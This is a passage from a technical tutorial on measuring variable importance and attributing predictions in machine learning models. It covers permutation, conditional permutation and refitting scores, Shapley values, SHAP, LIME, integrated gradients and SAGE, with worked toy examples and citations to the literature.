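Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking, but it matters to anyone comparing scores from two reports. Noise in the target changes the ratios but not the differences. Noise with variance 1 adds 1 to every error, so the differences stay at 8, 18 and 18, while the ratios are 9, 19 and 19. If the noise variance is 10, the ratios drop to 1.8, 2.8 and 2.8, although the model hasn't changed. With no noise, the ratios are undefined because the denominator is zero.

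Fisher and colleagues object that refitting compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either relies on the variable. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because both models come from the same training algorithm. Retraining also adds error to the score. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that with squared error, a useless variable's expected score is the new model's estimation error minus the original model's. If the new model's error is 0.2 and the original's is 0.3, the variable scores −0.1. The two errors rarely cancel exactly, because separate training runs can reach different solutions.

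### Shuffling without breaking the correlations

Conditional permutation replaces a case's value of the variable with a new one that fits the case's other values. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) describes one way to do this.

1. Train a helper model, such as a random forest, to predict x_j from the other variables.
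2. For each held-out case, split x_j into the helper's prediction and the residual, which is the part the helper missed.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Run the original model on the rebuilt values and compare its error with the old one.

A 50-year-old surgeon thus gets the typical income of 50-year-old surgeons, plus or minus another person's deviation. The formula is the same as for permutation importance, except that x_j′ now comes from the distribution of x_j given the other variables. The method needs one helper model per variable, but these can be much simpler than the main model.

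To see how much the choice matters, suppose the model and the target are both x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of the pair, removed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Conditional permutation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 7.6 |
| Refitting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Once x2 is known, only 19% of the variance of x1 remains, so conditional permutation and refitting measure only that part's contribution. Both variables look minor, though together they determine the outcome completely. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the pair's score cannot be calculated from the individual scores. They recommend removing correlated variables in pairs as well as one at a time.

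Shuffling residuals works properly only if their spread doesn't depend on the other variables. Surgeons' incomes vary more than cleaners', so a cleaner given a surgeon's residual could end up with a negative income. Borgonovo and colleagues tried the method on two variables that were spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the rebuilt values fell outside that range. They therefore convert each variable to a normal scale by rank, shuffle the residuals there and convert back. They prove that this reproduces the original distribution if the variables follow a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion. But Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that Gaussian methods do poorly in practice because the covariances are hard to estimate.

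Conditional permutation has an advantage over refitting for spotting useless variables. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that only one of its two models has to be right. If the main model doesn't use the variable, bad replacement values do no harm. If the replacement values are right, they predict the outcome as well as the real ones, even if the main model wrongly uses the variable. Refitting needs both of its models to be accurate, or at least wrong by the same amount.

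### What a zero or non-zero score implies

Analysts often read these scores as facts about the data. Ewald and colleagues worked out when that is justified. They distinguish whether a variable is associated with the outcome on its own from whether it adds information once all the other variables are known, and no single score can show both.

| Method | A non-zero score implies | A score of zero implies |
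|---|---|---|
| Permutation | x_j is associated with the outcome, if x_j is independent of the other variables given the outcome | No association, if in addition x_j is independent of the other variables overall and the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| Conditional permutation | x_j adds information to the other variables | It adds none, if the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| Refitting | x_j adds information to the other variables, if both models are optimal for squared error or cross-entropy | It adds none, if both models are optimal for cross-entropy |

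Cross-entropy is the usual error measure for predicted probabilities. The table describes exact scores, not estimates from a sample. Its entry for conditional permutation holds only if the replacement values follow the right distribution.

Concluding from a zero score that a variable is uninformative requires the stronger conditions, because a good model can leave out an informative variable. Suppose an outcome equals x2 on average and x1 determines its spread around x2. The best model for squared error predicts x2 and leaves out x1, so x1 scores zero by all three methods, even though it is needed to estimate how uncertain the forecast is. Ewald and colleagues also concede that it is virtually impossible to be certain that a model is optimal. In practice, a zero is therefore weak evidence that a variable is uninformative.

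The condition on non-zero permutation scores is just as important. Ewald and colleagues take an outcome y and a variable x1 that are independent and standard normal, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1. The model x1 − x2 always predicts 0, so its mean squared error is the variance of y, which is 1. After x1 is shuffled, the model predicts x1′ − x2, the difference between two independent draws, which has variance 2. The error rises to 1 + 2 = 3, so x1 gets a score of 2 although it is independent of y. Conditional permutation gives x1 a score of 0, because the helper model predicts x1 perfectly from x2 and there are no residuals to shuffle.

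The problem remains even when the variables are independent. Let x1 and x2 be two independent fair coin flips, and let y be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise (exclusive or). A model that computes this rule is always right. Knowing x1 alone doesn't help predict y, which is still 1 half the time. But shuffling x1 makes the model wrong in half the cases, so x1 gets a positive score. The score correctly reflects that x1 matters in combination with x2, and is wrong only as a measure of association between x1 and y. Shuffling raises the squared error to 0.5, while a model refitted without x1 always predicts 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. If the error is the share of wrong answers, both methods give 0.5.

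A spurious term like x1 − x2 can turn up in an ordinary trained model. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with five variables. The variables x1, x3 and x5 were independent, x2 was a nearly exact copy of x1, and x4 was a slightly noisier copy of x3. The target was x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus a little noise. They trained a linear model with pairwise interactions on 70% of the cases, and it explained 99.7% of the variance in the rest. But the model included the term 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2, which is almost exactly zero in unshuffled data. Shuffling either variable stops the two parts from cancelling, so both variables appeared relevant under permutation importance. By the arithmetic used for the toy model, that term alone gives x1 a score of about 0.26, compared with roughly 4 for x5.

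Permutation importance also missed x3, which is strongly associated with the target, presumably because the model used x4 instead. Conditional permutation and refitting both picked out x5, which Ewald and colleagues describe as the only variable that adds information to the rest. In fact, x4 also adds a little, since the target is computed from x4 and x3 is only an imperfect copy of it. A perfect refit would score x4 at about 0.02 and x5 at about 2.

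This kind of overlapping information also helps explain why permutation and refitting ranked the bicycle-rental variables differently. Ewald and colleagues conclude that the variables with non-zero refitting scores add information about rentals, though this assumes the forest and its refitted versions are close to optimal.

Hooker and Mentch found a sharper disagreement in the hourly version of the data, which has 14 variables. Temperature looked important by permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled its column and trained a new forest on the shuffled data. They shuffled the column instead of deleting it so that both forests had the same number of inputs. Season and month probably contain much of the information that a new forest would have used from temperature. An analyst who chose variables by their permutation scores might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could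 have made later predictions worse.

### The objection that shuffling creates impossible cases

If a model uses both sex and pregnancy as features, shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch argue that such records make permutation importance misleading, because the training data contain nothing like them and the model's predictions for them are unreliable.

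They tested this with ten variables whose true coefficients they had chosen. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and x9 had a coefficient of 1.2. When all the variables were independent, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked those two above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. Linear models still ranked the variables correctly, so the error requires both shuffling and a flexible model whose predictions go wrong where it has no data.

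A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. The 200 training cases therefore lay along a diagonal, with none in the corner where x1 is high and x2 is low. Each tree makes predictions for that corner by extrapolating from either the cases with high x1 or the cases with low x2, so the forest's predictions there depend on x2, although the outcome doesn't. Shuffling x2 moves many cases into the empty corners, which gives x2 a positive score. Neural networks had a different problem, with predictions in those corners varying widely across 100 networks trained on such data.

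The size of the distortion depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-variable experiment, and this time only the forest inflated the scores of x1 and x2. The neural network, which predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, gave them about the same scores as if they had been independent.

The same researchers found a far larger distortion in data on Boston house prices. For a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the squared error by about 220, far more than the total error of 84 from predicting the average price for every house. With their version of conditional permutation, ZN's score fell to about 0.7. A random forest's scores on the same data changed much less, probably because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and can't predict outside their range.

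One can reply that learning about the model itself requires impossible cases. Borgonovo and colleagues criticize plain shuffling, but they cite a proof that the total index based on it is zero only if the model doesn't depend on the variable. Conditional permutation doesn't guarantee this. If occupation and working hours predict an applicant's sex almost perfectly, sex could have a conditional score near zero even when a lender's model uses it heavily. An auditor looking for that use would want to change sex while holding the other variables fixed, even if this creates unusual applicants. Shuffling also imitates a broken sensor or a badly kept record. Fisher and colleagues mention that such scores can help identify variables that need precise measurement and situations in which a model may fail.

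This reply justifies using plain shuffling to detect whether a model depends on a variable, but it gives less support to using it to rank variables. Changes in the predictions for pregnant men count fully towards the score, though they have no bearing on what the model predicts for real patients. A pregnant man also has no true outcome, so the procedure compares the prediction with the outcome of the real patient whose record was altered. To study the model alone, it is cleaner to leave out the outcomes and measure the change in the output, as the total index does.

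### Training data and held-out data

A score can also mislead if it is computed on the model's training data. Suppose a decision tree has memorised its training data by splitting on customer numbers, which have no connection to the outcome. Shuffling the numbers in the training data ruins the memorised predictions, so customer number looks essential. On new customers, the real numbers help no more than shuffled ones, so the score is zero apart from chance. Ewald and colleagues cite experiments in which noise variables seemed important on training data, and advise computing scores only on cases not used for training. If the dataset is too small to set cases aside, cross-validation uses every case to test a model trained without it. Breiman's original method for forests similarly scored each tree on the cases left out of its training.

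Fisher and colleagues argue that held-out data are not strictly necessary. They prove a limit on how far the score from a sample can be from the true score. The limit applies to every model in a class at once, including one trained on the same sample, but it is tight only if the sample is large and the class is fairly simple. Large neural networks and fully grown forests can memorise their training data, so it is safer to score them on held-out data.

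### Testing whether a score differs from zero

A score from 200 held-out cases would differ somewhat on another 200. For one finished model, the score is the average across n cases of the error after removing the variable minus the error before. If s is the standard deviation of these differences, an approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96·s/√n. With an average of 0.5, s = 2 and 400 cases, the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.70.

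For plain permutation, such an interval may exclude zero even when the variable is useless, and more data make this more likely. Chamma and colleagues prove this for linear models. For example, suppose the outcome equals x2, x1 is useless but has a correlation of 0.9 with x2, and a slightly wrong fit produces the model 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2. The model's squared error is 0.002, which rises to 0.02 when x1 is shuffled. The resulting score of 0.018 describes this model correctly, and a larger test set only makes the estimate more precise, but the score doesn't show that x1 adds information about the outcome. Conditional permutation leaves the error at 0.002, so x1 gets a score of zero.

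If the question is about the training procedure, the interval must also allow for the different models that other training data would have produced. Researchers often draw many training samples from the same dataset, train a model on each and score it on the cases left out. Because these samples overlap, the scores are more alike than independent scores would be, and the usual formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Nadeau and Bengio's correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/R + n_test/n_train instead of 1/R, where R is the number of models. With 15 models, each trained on two thirds of the data, this makes the interval almost three times as wide. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for the R language, includes the uncorrected intervals only for comparison and warns that they are not valid for inference. The corrected intervals still contain the true value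 somewhat less often than they should, and researchers have tested them mainly on permutation importance.

Testing whether a score is exactly zero is difficult because, if a model ignores a variable completely, every case's difference is zero, and so is the standard deviation of those differences. A test that divides the average difference by its standard error then divides zero by zero. If the model has picked up a faint dependence on a useless variable, both numbers are tiny and their ratio can be misleadingly large. Chamma and colleagues proposed a test of this kind for conditional permutation and argued that it controls false positives in large samples. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, reply that it does not account for this problem. They propose a test with a corrected variance, and another whose guarantee holds in small samples but depends on how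 accurate the replacement values are. For refitting, one solution is to measure the two models' errors on separate cases, so that the difference keeps some variance even when the true score is zero, though Ewald and colleagues note that this uses the data less efficiently.

Recent simulations have checked how often the intervals contain the true score, which is called their coverage. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) computes refitting scores from an ensemble of models, each trained on a small random subset of cases and variables. Every variable is absent from some of these models, so no refitting is necessary. Over 100 repetitions, its 90% intervals had adequate coverage in most settings, for both a relevant variable and a useless one, but fell short in a few. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports average coverage of at least 90% for useless variables, both for its own measure and for the competitors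 it tested. It left out a decorrelated version of refitting because the standard error is too hard to derive. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) tested a score that divides the model's accuracy among the variables by Shapley's method. Coverage of its 95% intervals ranged from 86% to 100%, depending on the settings and the variable. With only 50 repetitions, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so most of that range could be chance.

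## Dividing a prediction among its variables

Attribution methods help explain individual predictions, such as the low score a model gave a refused loan applicant. They give each variable a share of the difference between her prediction and a reference prediction. A loss of accuracy averaged over thousands of other people can't explain her score. The shares are obvious if the model simply adds up one effect per variable, but an interaction belongs to no single variable, so how to divide it is a matter of choice.

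The most widely used rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's earnings among its members when some of them earn more together than apart. To apply his rule to a model, researchers treat the variables as the team's members and the prediction as the earnings.

### The Shapley value step by step

A coalition S is a set of variables whose values we know. Its value, v(S), is the model's average output when the variables in S have their values from the case being explained and the others are unknown. There are several ways to fill in the unknown values, and they can give different results when variables are correlated. In the toy model f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, we can set each unknown variable to its average, which is 0. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this shortcut is exact when the variables are independent and the model is linear in each one separately.

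Three variables form eight coalitions. The table gives each coalition's value for the usual case (1, 2, 0) and for (1, 2, 1), where the interaction is not zero.

| Known variables | v(S) at (1, 2, 0) | v(S) at (1, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 2 | 2 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 2 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 6 |
| all three | 2 | 8 |

We reveal the variables one at a time and record how much each one changes the value. This change is the variable's marginal contribution, and it can depend on which variables we have already revealed. A variable's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders.

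At (1, 2, 0), x1 adds 2 in each of the six orders and x2 and x3 never add anything, so the Shapley values are (2, 0, 0). At (1, 2, 1), x1 again adds 2, but x2 adds 6 if we already know x3 and 0 if we don't. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so x2 gets the average, 3. By the same reasoning x3 also gets 3, and the Shapley values are (2, 3, 3).

Nobody has to list the orders, because many of them give the same contribution. For d variables the formula is:

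φ_i = Σ [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks variable i, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three variables, this share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single variable and 1/3 for the pair. For x2 at (1, 2, 1), the formula gives (1/3)·0 + (1/6)·0 + (1/6)·6 + (1/3)·6 = 3, as before.

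Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one. For a prediction this is completeness.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy: a variable that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the game is the sum of two games, each variable's share is the sum of its shares in the two. For models this is part of linearity, which also covers multiplying a model by a constant.

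A variable's Shapley value can also be written in terms of the pieces behind the Sobol indices, each evaluated at the case being explained. It equals the variable's own piece, plus half of every pair piece that includes the variable, plus a third of every such triple piece, and so on.

A linear model with independent variables has no terms for pairs or triples of variables, and the share of x_j is its coefficient times x_j minus its average, (x_j − average). This removes the problem with units. For an applicant who earns $10,000 above the average, a coefficient of 0.002 per dollar and one of 2 per thousand dollars both give income a share of 20.

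### Zero share, large effect

For the case (1, 2, 0), the derivatives were (2, 0, 6) and the Shapley values are (2, 0, 0), so x3 ranks first by derivative but ties for last by Shapley value. Its Shapley value is zero because x3 is at its average, so learning its value doesn't change the expected output. Yet raising x3 by 0.5 increases the output from 2 to 5. An applicant who read the zero as "x3 makes no difference" would miss the variable that could help her most. After the increase, the Shapley values are (2, 1.5, 1.5), so x2's value has also risen, although x2 itself did not change.

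A positive share can mislead in the same way. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, take the one-variable model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so x has a share of +2. She might conclude that a higher x would raise her score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in x would lower it. A share only compares the case with the reference. Changing the input and running the model again is a safer way to advise someone on what to change.

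### How SHAP estimates the shares

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. A variable's SHAP value is its Shapley value when v(S) is the model's expected output given the variables in S. The definition was close to earlier proposals, but Lundberg and Lee added faster ways to estimate the values and showed how several existing methods were related.

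The difficulty is the number of coalitions. Each variable is either in or out, so d variables form 2^d coalitions. The bicycle-rental model has 12 variables and therefore 4,096 coalitions. If we average each coalition's output over 100 reference days, explaining one day takes about 410,000 predictions. With 30 variables, there are more than a billion coalitions.

One option is to sample orders of the variables instead of evaluating all of them. Each pass starts from a reference case, switches its variables one at a time, in random order, to the values of the case being explained, and records each change in the output. With d variables, a pass takes d + 1 model runs and gives one marginal contribution for each variable. The average over many passes, with a fresh reference case each time, approaches the Shapley values.

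KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own general method, gets the same values from a regression:

1. Draw coalitions at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights below.
2. For each coalition, keep the case's values for its members, take the other values from reference cases, run the model and average the outputs.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these averages from which variables were present. Fix the intercept at the reference prediction and make the coefficients add up to the prediction minus the reference.
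4. Use the coefficients as the scores.

The weight of a coalition with s of the d variables is:

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size s) · s · (d − s) ]

With ten variables, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five has a weight of 0.0014, so the regression gives the most weight to coalitions that contain almost none or almost all of the variables. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, which is why step 3 fixes the intercept and the total.

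For (1, 2, 1), all six partial coalitions have the same weight, and the best coefficients that add up to 8 are 2, 3 and 3. These are the exact Shapley values, even though the regression fits the model poorly, missing four of the six coalition values by 3.

Lundberg and Lee compared the estimators on two decision trees, one that used 10 variables and one that used 3 of 100, with 200 repetitions at each sample size. KernelSHAP with a penalised regression was more accurate than order sampling for the same number of model runs. It can still be slow because, according to *FastSHAP* (2021), it often needs many samples for an accurate estimate and must solve a new problem for each prediction. The paper proposes training a second model once to estimate the values, which moves most of the computation to training.

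*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes an algorithm that computes the values for decision trees without sampling. It goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all coalitions would end up in each leaf. It handles each tree separately and adds the results, which additivity allows. Its running time is proportional to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves and D the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 1.2 million steps per case, even if the model has a thousand variables. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) removes one of the two factors of D.

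Some other models also have a structure that makes exact values practical to compute. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm for a family of statistical models that already consist of separate parts for individual variables and for combinations of them.

### LIME, a local linear fit

KernelSHAP's regression is based on LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a year before KernelSHAP. LIME samples inputs near the case being explained and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model with few variables to the outputs, giving closer samples more weight, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

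The result depends on what "near" means. If we draw neighbours of (1, 2, 0) by adding independent random amounts to each variable, as likely to be positive as negative, the best-fitting coefficients for the toy model are 2, 0 and 6, the same as the derivatives. For text and images, however, LIME usually switches parts of the input on or off. If we do that here by replacing a variable with its average to switch it off, the coefficients are 2, 0 and 0, because x3 is already at its average of 0 and never changes.

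The scores also depend on how the samples are weighted. At (1, 2, 1), counting only the samples with at most one variable switched off gives coefficients of 2, 6 and 6. These add up to 14, although the prediction exceeds the reference by only 8, because the whole interaction disappears when either x2 or x3 is missing and so it is counted twice. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rough judgement, and prove that only KernelSHAP's weights give scores with the Shapley properties. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the two sets of weights divide nonlinear effects quite differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling also introduces uncertainty, so an analyst should run it several times before trusting the ranking.

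### Integrated gradients

Neural networks have derivatives that are cheap to compute, and integrated gradients use them to divide a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from a reference input x′ to the case x and average the derivatives along it:

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the case. In practice, the analyst computes the derivatives at evenly spaced points on the line and averages them.

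For the case (1, 2, 0) and a reference of (0, 0, 0), the points on the line are (α, 2α, 0). The derivative with respect to x1 is always 2, and x1 moves by 1, so its score is 2. The derivative with respect to x2 is 3·x3, which is 0 all along the line, so x2's score is 0. The derivative with respect to x3 is 6α, which averages 3, but x3 doesn't move, so its score is 0. Integrated gradients therefore give (2, 0, 0), the same as the Shapley values.

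This method fixes the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the plain derivative gave x a score of 0 at x = 2. Between 0 and 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

That equality is called completeness, and it holds for any model with derivatives almost everywhere. If the computed scores don't add up to the difference between the two predictions, the analyst needs more points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. By comparison, sampling a single order of the pixels in a 10,000-pixel image takes about 10,000 model runs.

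Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function min(x1, x2), with a reference of (0, 0) and the case (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x1 is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. Shapley's method changes one variable at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever variable changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

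"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" defends its method, integrated gradients, with a list of axioms. Besides completeness and linearity, these require that a variable the function doesn't depend on gets a score of zero, and that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs get identical scores. Any smooth path from the reference to the case gives a method with these properties, provided no variable reverses direction along the way. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry, which requires equal scores for two variables that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both the reference and the case. Some methods that average over several paths satisfy symmetry too, including Shapley's.

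Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain axioms. They give four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a stated class. One set combines linearity, completeness and a score of zero for unused variables with a stronger condition on how symmetric variables compare.

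### From one case to a whole population

There are several ways to turn these shares into a global score, and they rank the toy model's variables differently. We can see why from the local Shapley values, which are 2·x1 for x1 and 1.5·x2·x3 for each of x2 and x3.

| Global score | What it measures | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Average size of a variable's share, ignoring signs | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
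| Shapley effects | Share of the output's variance | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| SAGE, with squared error | Share of the reduction in error | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The mean absolute SHAP value ranks x1 first. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.80, so x1 gets 2·0.80 = 1.60. The product of two independent standard normal variables has an average absolute value of about 0.64, so x2 and x3 get 1.5·0.64 = 0.95 each.

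Shapley effects apply Shapley's rule to the variance of the model's output. The value of a coalition is the variance of the model's expected output given the variables in it. This is 4 for x1 alone, 0 for x2 or x3 alone, 9 for x2 and x3 together, and 13 for all three. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state that when the variables are independent, the rule divides the variance of each interaction equally among its members. So x1 gets 4, and x2 and x3 get 4.5 each. Dividing these by 13 gives the scores in the table.

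The order changes because halving an effect quarters its variance. The first method splits the interaction 3·x2·x3, which has a variance of 9, into two halves of 1.5·x2·x3, each with a variance of 2.25. These add up to only 4.5. The other 4.5 comes from the two halves always rising and falling together, which separate scores for each variable don't capture. x1 is not part of any interaction, so it keeps all its variance. Before the split, the average size of the interaction is 1.91, which is larger than x1's 1.60.

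Using variance instead of absolute size still ranks x1 first. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) takes the variance of each variable's local Shapley values and rescales the results to add up to 1. The toy model's variances are 4, 2.25 and 2.25, which rescale to 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The analyst has to decide whether to divide an effect and then measure the shares, or measure the effect and then divide it. Dividing first keeps only 1/k of the variance of an interaction among k variables.

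Another drawback of dividing first is that a variable's own effect and its interactions can cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value, as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out. In one of its models, x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the share of x1 is x1 + x1·x2 if the variables are independent with mean 0. At x1 = 3 and x2 = −1 this is 3 − 3 = 0, although both parts are large. The paper suggests taking the absolute values of the separate parts before adding them.

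Shapley effects are most useful when variables are correlated, because they still add up to 1. The two barometers that always agree get 0.5 each, whereas their first-order indices were both 1 and their total indices both 0. Owen and Prieur prove that the effects are never negative and that any two variables that determine each other get equal scores. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes them as convenient because readers can interpret them as percentages, but also lists limitations.

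Like first-order indices, Shapley effects can be positive for a variable the model doesn't use. If the model is f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.8, Owen and Prieur's formula gives x1 a score of 0.68 and x2 a score of 0.32. Shapley effects also take many model runs to estimate, and *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) mentions an emulator as the usual remedy.

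### Dividing the reduction in error

SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the same rule to accuracy. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines the value of a coalition as the error from always predicting the average output, minus the error when the model is given only the variables in the coalition. If the toy model predicts its target perfectly and we use squared error, these values match those for Shapley effects, so the scores are (4, 4.5, 4.5).

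Shapley effects and SAGE scores diverge when the model is wrong. Suppose the true outcome is only 2·x1, but the model wrongly includes the term 3·x2·x3. The Shapley effects don't change, since they don't use the outcomes. The full model has a squared error of 9, which is worse than the error of 4 from always predicting 0. SAGE gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 and x3 scores of −4.5 each, for a total of −5. The negative scores show that x2 and x3 cause the added error.

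Covert and colleagues argue that other error-based scores use too few coalitions. Refitting the model without one variable compares the full set only with sets that lack one variable, and gave the toy model scores of (4, 9, 9). Scoring each variable by how well it predicts alone would give (4, 0, 0), because x2 and x3 are useless without each other. SAGE averages over coalitions of every size, including these two extremes. It also avoids a problem with refitting, which gives zero to both variables in an identical pair.

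The algorithm estimates the scores by sampling cases and orders together, without computing a full explanation for any single case. After n samples, the variance of the estimates is proportional to 1/n. Covert and colleagues suggest stopping once the largest standard error is a small fraction (such as 1%) of the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

### Whether the axioms justify the scores

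Lundberg and Lee regard the uniqueness theorem as a strong reason to use SHAP values. The theorem shows that only one method has all the listed properties, but it doesn't show that an explanation needs them. Kumar and colleagues question additivity, quoting a game theory textbook's description of this axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", symmetry and dummy.

Additivity makes sense for a random forest, whose prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, but it is harder to justify for a model that multiplies its inputs. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent variables with mean 0, where every coalition except the full one has a value of 0. Each of the d variables then gets f(x)/d, whatever their individual values. In the toy model, x2 and x3 always get equal shares. At (1, 2, 0), x2 is two standard deviations above its average and x3 is at its average,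 yet both get 0. Kumar and colleagues conclude that such scores are uninformative for a reader who wants to know which changes would move the prediction most.

Additivity is hard to give up. Kumar and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the other axioms and divides the total equally among all the variables that matter, but they agree that it would be useless for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee's theorem uses consistency instead of additivity. Consistency requires that a variable's score not fall if the model changes so that the variable adds at least as much to every coalition as before. This rules out the equal division, because a variable's score would drop whenever another variable's effect shrank. So the equal shares for a product don't depend on the additivity axiom alone. In the toy model they already follow from symmetry, because x2 and x3 add the same amount to every coalition.

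Completeness is the more questionable requirement in that example. It requires the scores to include the 6 that the interaction contributes at (1, 2, 1), and a list with one number per variable can only do this by assigning the 6 to x2 and x3. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a family of Shapley interactions that relaxes the limit of one number per variable. The family ranges from a single number for each variable to a separate number for every combination of variables. Scoring every combination would give 2 for x1 and 6 for x2 and x3 together, which describes the model better. With many variables, however, the list becomes unreadable, since each added variable doubles the number of combinations.

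People seem to find Shapley's division natural in simple cases. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people about three men who together earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others got four and none. Shapley's rule gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. In this test and a similar one with 30 people, the most common answers matched SHAP much better than they matched the competing methods. But the participants were asked to divide credit, so the result supports Shapley's rule as a way of doing that. It doesn't show that divided credit helps anyone understand a model.

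Another problem is deciding which variables count as players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a variable can change every variable's score if the coalition values take correlations into account. Suppose we add x4, a copy of x3, to the toy model's data. At (1, 2, 1), x2 now adds 6 whenever x3 or x4 comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. Its share rises from 3 to 4, while x3 and x4 get 1 each. The predictions are the same, but x2 and x3 no longer tie. An auditor could make a sensitive variable look less important by listing a close proxy beside it.

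*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a stricter objection, based on logic. It calls a variable relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction, and shows that a relevant variable can have a Shapley value of 0 while an irrelevant variable has a nonzero one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur for true-or-false functions with any number of variables.

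Shapley values and the logical definition of relevance can disagree, as an example of our own shows. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is 1, both variables are fair coin flips, and we want to explain the case x1 = 1, x2 = 0. Since x1 = 1 guarantees the output, x2 is irrelevant by the logical definition. But x2 has a Shapley value of −0.125, because learning that x2 is 0 before we know x1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. Both answers are correct by their own definitions, but the logical one is better suited to finding which values were enough to settle a decision.

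In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that completeness, linearity and a score of zero for unused variables force the scores of a smooth model to equal the derivative times the distance from the reference, plus a remainder. Their limit on the remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear, so the axioms leave little freedom in scoring a nearly linear model and considerably more when the variables interact strongly. At (1, 2, 0), the derivative times the distance gives (2, 0, 0), and the remainder is zero. At (1, 2, 1), it gives (2, 6, 6), while Shapley values and integrated gradients both give (2, 3, 3).

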